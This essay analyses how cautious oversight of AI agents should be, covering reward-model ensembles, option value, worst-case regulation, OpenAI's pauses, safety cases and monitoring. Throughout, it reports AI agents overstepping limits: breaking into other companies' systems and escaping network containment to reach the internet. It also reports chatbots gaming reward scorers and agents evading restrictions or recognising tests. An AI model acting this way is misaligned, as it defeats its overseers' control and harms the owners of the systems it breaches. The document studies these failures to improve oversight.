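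*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules using five small scorers, with a much larger one standing in for the truth. The researchers used each rule to pick the highest-scoring answer from as many as 12,500, and in some tests they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data. With mislabelled data, picking by the average score eventually made the answers worse, while picking by the lowest score or the penalised average did not. All three rules beat a single scorer, by up to about 75% with mislabelled data. When the researchers trained the chatbot on the scores rather than just picking answers, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the chatbot's original behaviour.

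*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found less support for using the worst case. In its tests, some of which used human ratings, taking the lowest score worked less well than taking the average, the median or a penalised average. Combining scorers helped, especially when each had its own initial training, but it did not stop the chatbot from exploiting errors that all of them shared. Summaries became too short when the scorers rewarded factual accuracy and too long when they rewarded general quality.

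The exponential version of the smooth ambiguity rule can explain part of the difference. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule also applies to scorers, with the average and the lowest score as its extremes. Using only the lowest score ignores the other scores, so it can do badly when there are few scorers or when they make similar mistakes. The penalised average approximates the rule well if the scores follow a bell curve.

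Adding a penalty of *t*/2 times the variance to the average loss matches the exponential rule when losses follow a bell curve, but failure risks do not. In the worked case with *t* = 0.2, this approximation gives an equivalent loss of only $2.21m, while the exponential rule gives $2.70m. At *t* = 2.1, the approximation gives $10.2m, which is more than the expected loss under High. A firm with so few models can easily calculate the exact formula, so it has no reason to use the approximation.

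Cautious early training can make an AI system less safe later, though developers often assume the opposite. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that early training that kept a system closer to known behaviour led it to exploit the scorers more once it went on learning from new answers. This happened when those answers were unlike anything the scorers had learned from. A firm should therefore not relax its gate merely because the developer trained the agent cautiously.

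No rule for combining estimates can correct an error that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that such an error is invisible in the scores, because scorers that make the same mistake agree with one another. They also calculate how many independent scorers a group is worth. If *J* scorers are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

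$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them can do better than two independent ones. The remaining error matters more as the search covers more answers, but this effect grows slowly. If the errors have thin tails, as in a bell curve, going from 10 answers to 10,000 only doubles the limit on how far the winning answer's average score can overstate its quality.

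The same reasoning applies to a gate whose models all rely on the same logs or tests. If those logs omit some kinds of harm, even the highest probability the models give may be too low. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding such an error takes an outside measure of the truth, or further assumptions about how the errors arise. Two outside measures that work in different ways are better than one, because noise in a single measure can look like an error that all the models share. A firm could have people inspect a random sample of the actions its gate permits, and separately compare the agent's logs with its customers' own records.

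## Deciding how cautious oversight should be

Whoever oversees an agent, such as a manager or a regulator, should decide how cautious to be by considering how large the possible loss is, whether anyone can undo it, who would bear it, what useful work a refusal would prevent, and how quickly evidence arrives.

A firm may misjudge the size of a loss because it doesn't bear all of it. Suppose the firm in the worked case has only $20m in assets. A severe failure costing $100m would bankrupt it, and its customers and creditors would bear the other $80m. Even under High, its own expected loss is only $2m, so it would stop the reviews to save $3m, however much it disliked ambiguity. Telling it to plan for the worst model wouldn't change its decision, so it needs an overseer who counts the whole loss.

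Suppose a backup system would cut the total cost of a severe failure to $20m. Stopping the reviews would then gain at least $1m under every model, so every rule would lead the firm to stop them. The backup is worth $1m a year to a firm that plans for the worst case and $1.09m to one that averages. People who disagree about how cautious to be may therefore still agree to pay for a way to recover. But a backup can only restore deleted data, so it wouldn't help with data that an agent has leaked.

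The firm needs to gather evidence about its agent while that evidence still applies. The agent gets about 20 tasks a year that it can't finish within its permissions, so the firm needs about three months to see how it handles five of them. If the developer replaces the agent every two months, the firm will always be judging its current agent by the record of an older one.

### The option value of waiting

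Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Development is permanent, so developing now rules out preserving the area later. They showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should subtract the value of that lost choice, called option value, from the benefits of developing now.

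Suppose stopping the reviews would mean dismissing reviewers the firm could never replace. If the firm keeps the reviews for another year, it can run tests in that time that will show which model is right. Stopping now gains $1.64m a year on average. Waiting gains nothing in the first year, then an average of 0.6 × $2.9m + 0.3 × $2m, or $2.34m a year, because the firm will keep the reviews if High is right. Compared with stopping now, waiting costs $1.64m once and gains $0.70m in each later year. Ignoring interest, the firm should stop now if it counts only two later years, and wait if it counts three or more.

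This argument for waiting holds even if the firm is not averse to ambiguity, but only under two conditions. First, the decision must be hard to reverse. If the firm could rehire its reviewers at no cost, it should stop the reviews now, run the tests anyway, and resume the reviews if High turned out to be right. Second, the evidence must arrive during the wait. If the firm can learn only from unreviewed work, it will learn nothing by waiting, and a small trial makes more sense.

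The prospect of learning can even justify less caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, modelled people who benefit today from something that may harm them later, such as a polluting product. Before they decide how much to use in future, scientists will discover how harmful it is. This has two effects on what people should do today. They can afford to use more now, because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad. But the chance of bad news also makes their future less certain, which is a reason to hold something back. For a broad class of preferences, the second effect is stronger only if

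$$-\frac{u'''(c)}{u''(c)} \;>\; 2\left(-\frac{u''(c)}{u'(c)}\right)$$

Here *u* is the benefit from consuming an amount *c*. The left side, called prudence, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes someone save. The right side is twice their aversion to risk. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Many estimates of γ are above 1, and for people with such values, the prospect of learning is a reason to use more today.

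An overseer can't justify a strict rule just by pointing out that safety research will improve. The overseer also has to identify an option that an early release would remove, such as withdrawing an AI system, which is no longer possible once others have copied it.

### What a test is worth under each rule

Suppose a laboratory could tell the firm for certain which model is right. The amount the firm should pay for this differs greatly depending on which of the rules it uses.

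| Rule | Value without the test | Value with a free test | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $1.6m | $2.3m | $0.7m |
| Smooth rule, *t* = 0.2 | $0.3m | $2.3m | $2.0m |
| Smooth rule, *t* = 0.5 | $0 | $2.1m | $2.1m |
| Worst case in a ball of 0.37 nats | $0 | $1.4m | $1.4m |
| Worst case over all three models | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An averaging firm would pay $0.70m, because the test would save it from stopping the reviews if High were right. Moderately cautious firms would pay two or three times as much, since the test removes the uncertainty they dislike. But a firm that follows the full worst-case rule would pay nothing, even though the test could clear the agent. In its worst case, the test shows that High is right, and the firm keeps the reviews, as it would have done without the test.

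A strict worst-case planner is even less willing to use an imperfect test. Suppose the firm plans to stop the reviews if the agent stays within its permissions on five impossible tasks in a row. Under High, the agent has a 3% chance of passing by luck, which gives the plan an expected loss of about $0.22m, so the planner would reject it even if the test were free. By the firm's own weights, however, the plan gains an average of $1.79m a year compared with keeping the reviews forever.

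The firm can avoid this problem by using its weights to choose which tests to buy, then deciding on release by planning for the worst of the models that are still credible after the results. A firm committed to this policy should pay up to $2.34m for the perfect test, more than three times what an averaging firm would pay, because its reviews would never end without that test.

Releasing the agent in stages helps when a test can't show how it behaves unwatched. The firm could start by ending review only for work in which a failure costs at most $1m, which might save $30,000 a year. If High is right, this loses $70,000 a year on average instead of $7m. The strict worst-case rule forbids even this first stage, but the confidence rule can allow it.

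### The case for worst-case regulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the worst-case rule a terrible idea for most regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off. But *Maximin* (2020) describes conditions under which the rule is attractive. In some of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis leads to the same choice, because the worst outcome is fairly likely, or is so bad that it dominates the calculation even at a low probability. The rule adds to cost-benefit analysis when the distribution of harm has a fat tail, or when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein hesitates to apply it if preventing the worst outcome is very expensive or means giving up very large benefits.

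The worked case fits these conditions poorly. Its loss can't exceed $100m, the firm has at least rough weights, and the reviews cost more than twice the average expected loss. An AI system that might help someone build a biological weapon fits them much better, if little would be lost by a delay.

The standard objection is that precautions create dangers too, as Sunstein argued at length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator who had to prevent every possible catastrophe could neither act nor refrain from acting. In the worked case, suppose that reviews delay security fixes, and that somebody proposes a model in which the delay causes a 9% yearly chance of a $100m break-in. The worst-case loss is now $9m from keeping the reviews and $7m from stopping them, so under the same rule the firm should stop them. The rule often favours whichever option people have imagined fewer disasters for.

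OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. A regulator who delayed defenders' access could waste that period, and the loss would be as irreversible as a bad release. This argument may be right even though OpenAI sells the systems in question and so benefits from it.

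Supporters of worst-case rules can reply that the dangers of caution should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the dangers of release, and that seems right. The overseer should list credible models for both options and ask whether each danger would become apparent in time to change course. A delay is often easier to reverse than a release, though not always, as the defender's window shows.

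### Thresholds in company frameworks and law

Some industries put a number on the acceptable probability of disaster. Aircraft makers generally have to show that they expect a catastrophic system failure less than about once per billion flight hours. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead puts a number on the harm, covering risks that an AI system will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

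OpenAI estimates probabilities for several of these risks, but it sorts AI systems into tiers by what they can do. A system reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a system with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For systems in the top tier, "Critical," it also requires safeguards during development.

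OpenAI has sometimes treated a system as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is close to a worst-case rule for capabilities. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI then relies on a documented justification with "appropriate safety margins". It could make that judgement by averaging, planning for the worst case, or instinct. A framework can therefore be very cautious in assessing what a system might be able to do but much less cautious in deciding whether to release it.

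### Pauses and safety cases

Committing in advance to stop is an older idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause if they didn't have the promised safeguards. OpenAI first paused in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test in July, and there was preliminary evidence that an unreleased AI system, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's policy had committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI confirmed Astra's status only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, so it had paused before it knew whether Astra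 would reach the Critical level.

The second pause followed the failure of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On September 20, an agent found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. The safety case had therefore left out the correct model of the risk, in which the agent could reach the internet.

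The second assumption held. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable systems until October 1. It can now halt a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that takes one action a second could take 9,000 actions in two and a half hours but only 35 in 35 seconds. Stopping faster makes more losses recoverable, if somebody notices the problem.

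OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting three-stage system, with a safety review between stages. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. When staff start using the AI system for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, automated filters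 and monitoring, and continues to after public release.

The research stage resembles planning for the worst, since containment is supposed to work even if the agent behaves badly. The later stages depend more on alignment, even as the possible damage grows. OpenAI requires more tests before each step, but those are much less reassuring if agents can recognise a test. Under the confidence rule, an overseer would instead want to rely less on disputed assumptions as the stakes rise.

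### What stopping costs

Monitoring takes about 20% of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of ordinary computing, so permanent monitoring may use more resources than either of OpenAI's short pauses did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that such costs will reduce profits, delay new agents and make it harder for smaller developers to compete.

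A developer who holds back alone may also lose ground to rivals, according to OpenAI's argument as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared rules would reduce this risk, because everyone would stop at the same threshold. OpenAI has proposed such rules, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a system, but has left the exact threshold open. Governments may not impose one soon. In September, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

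Anthropic's agents had also broken into real systems, but it argued in August that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. The two companies may have decided differently just because they had different evidence about their own systems. But they also had to judge their own safeguards while competing with each other, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither was stopping altogether. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a decision reflects a belief about the danger, a degree of caution or a business interest, just as they can't tell which of these is behind an insurer's premium.

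### A graded policy

No single rule suits all these decisions, so an overseer could match the rule to the type of loss. Under a graded policy, the firm averages its models when losses are frequent but recoverable, gives extra weight to pessimistic models when losses are large but bounded, and plans for the worst credible model when harm is irreversible. The table applies this policy to three agents, using the failure rates of Low, Middle and High for each.

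| Kind of loss | Example | Saving from stopping reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and recoverable | 10,000 tasks a year, $1,000 to fix each error | $300,000 | Average loss of $136,000: stop |
| Large but bounded | The worked case | $3m | $2.70m with *t* = 0.2: stop, but only just |
| Irreversible | A 3% limit on the yearly chance of publishing a million patients' records | $12m | 10% under High: keep |

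Averaging works well for the first agent because mistakes show up quickly. The models predict about 1, 8 or 83 errors in the first month. If High is right, the firm can bring back the reviews after losing about $58,000.

The policy doesn't settle whether to keep the reviews for the second agent. Raising *t* from 0.2 to 0.23 makes the decision a tie, and with a 0.37-nat ball around the weights, the firm should keep them. The firm should start by testing the agent instead of arguing about which degree of caution is correct, because at *t* = 0.2, knowing which model is right is worth about $2m to it.

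The third agent shows why an irreversible harm may need a limit on its probability. If the firm put the cost of the leak at $100m, the expected loss would be at most $10m, and even a worst-case planner would accept that loss to save $12m. The limit forbids this because the patients bear the harm and no payment can make their records private again. The agent would meet the limit if evidence ruled out High.

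Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five require firm guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities for other risks. Such guarantees are difficult for AI because nobody designs a system's inner workings part by part. A developer can guarantee more about what an agent can reach than about what it will try to do, but even a guarantee about reach failed at OpenAI in September.

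Bradley describes a family of rules that would suit the strictest level. They accept an action only if its expected benefit reaches a required minimum under every model worth considering. An overseer could use such a rule to remove unacceptable options, then average the models to choose among the rest. This keeps some of the protection of a worst-case rule without basing every choice on the worst case.

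### Objections from both sides

People who want less caution can object that almost any harm is irreversible for somebody. If an agent would speed up the development of a medicine, the deaths of patients during a delay are as irreversible as any deaths a bad release might cause. An overseer who applied the strictest rule only to the harms of release would be hiding a preference for the status quo. The policy is defensible only if it treats both kinds of death alike, but the strictest rule may then forbid every option. If it does, the overseer has to use weights, even rough ones.

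People who want more caution can object that small failures and catastrophes may have the same cause. An agent that oversteps its permissions to fix a coding task may do the same when it controls payments, so averaging over minor errors could mean ignoring a warning. Firms would also have a reason to divide one dangerous decision into many small ones, unless the overseer adds up their stakes. The overseer should treat any deliberate evasion of a restriction as evidence about the larger risks, even if it did no harm.

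Both sides have reason to worry about who chooses the list of models and the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company therefore chooses the evidence, sets the limit and judges its own compliance. A regulator would have different biases, because people will blame officials for a disaster they permitted but seldom for a benefit they delayed. Touzet and colleagues outline one way to divide the work, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have already set.

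When the firm sets the cut-off matters, because a small change to it can reverse a decision. After 30 failure-free years, High's weight in the worked case is 0.52%, just above the cut-off of 0.5%, so the firm has to keep the reviews. Somebody who wanted to stop them could raise the cut-off to 0.6% and call it a technical adjustment. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Fixing the criteria that early makes such a change much easier to notice.

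### Signs of too much or too little caution

Excessive caution is hard to detect because an agent that nobody uses leaves no record. One sign is that the overseer can't name any result that would change the decision. Another is that the agent never gets more freedom, even though reviewers have found almost nothing wrong for a long time. The overseer should also check whether staff are using unapproved agents to avoid the reviews, since in that case a strict rule can increase the danger.

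Near misses may be the first sign of too little caution. Other warning signs include outsiders discovering incidents before the company does, developers changing a threshold after seeing a result, and monitoring alarms that nobody can act on in time to stop the agent. A false assumption in a safety case is also a warning, though one false assumption doesn't show that the whole policy was careless.

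The firm can make some of these signs more precise by comparing its logs with its models. Exactly five violations in a year would be surprising under all three models. The chance of five or more is 0.3% under Low and Middle, and the chance of five or fewer is 2% under High. If the firm saw five, it would have good reason to think its list was missing a model, and should add one before changing how cautious it is.
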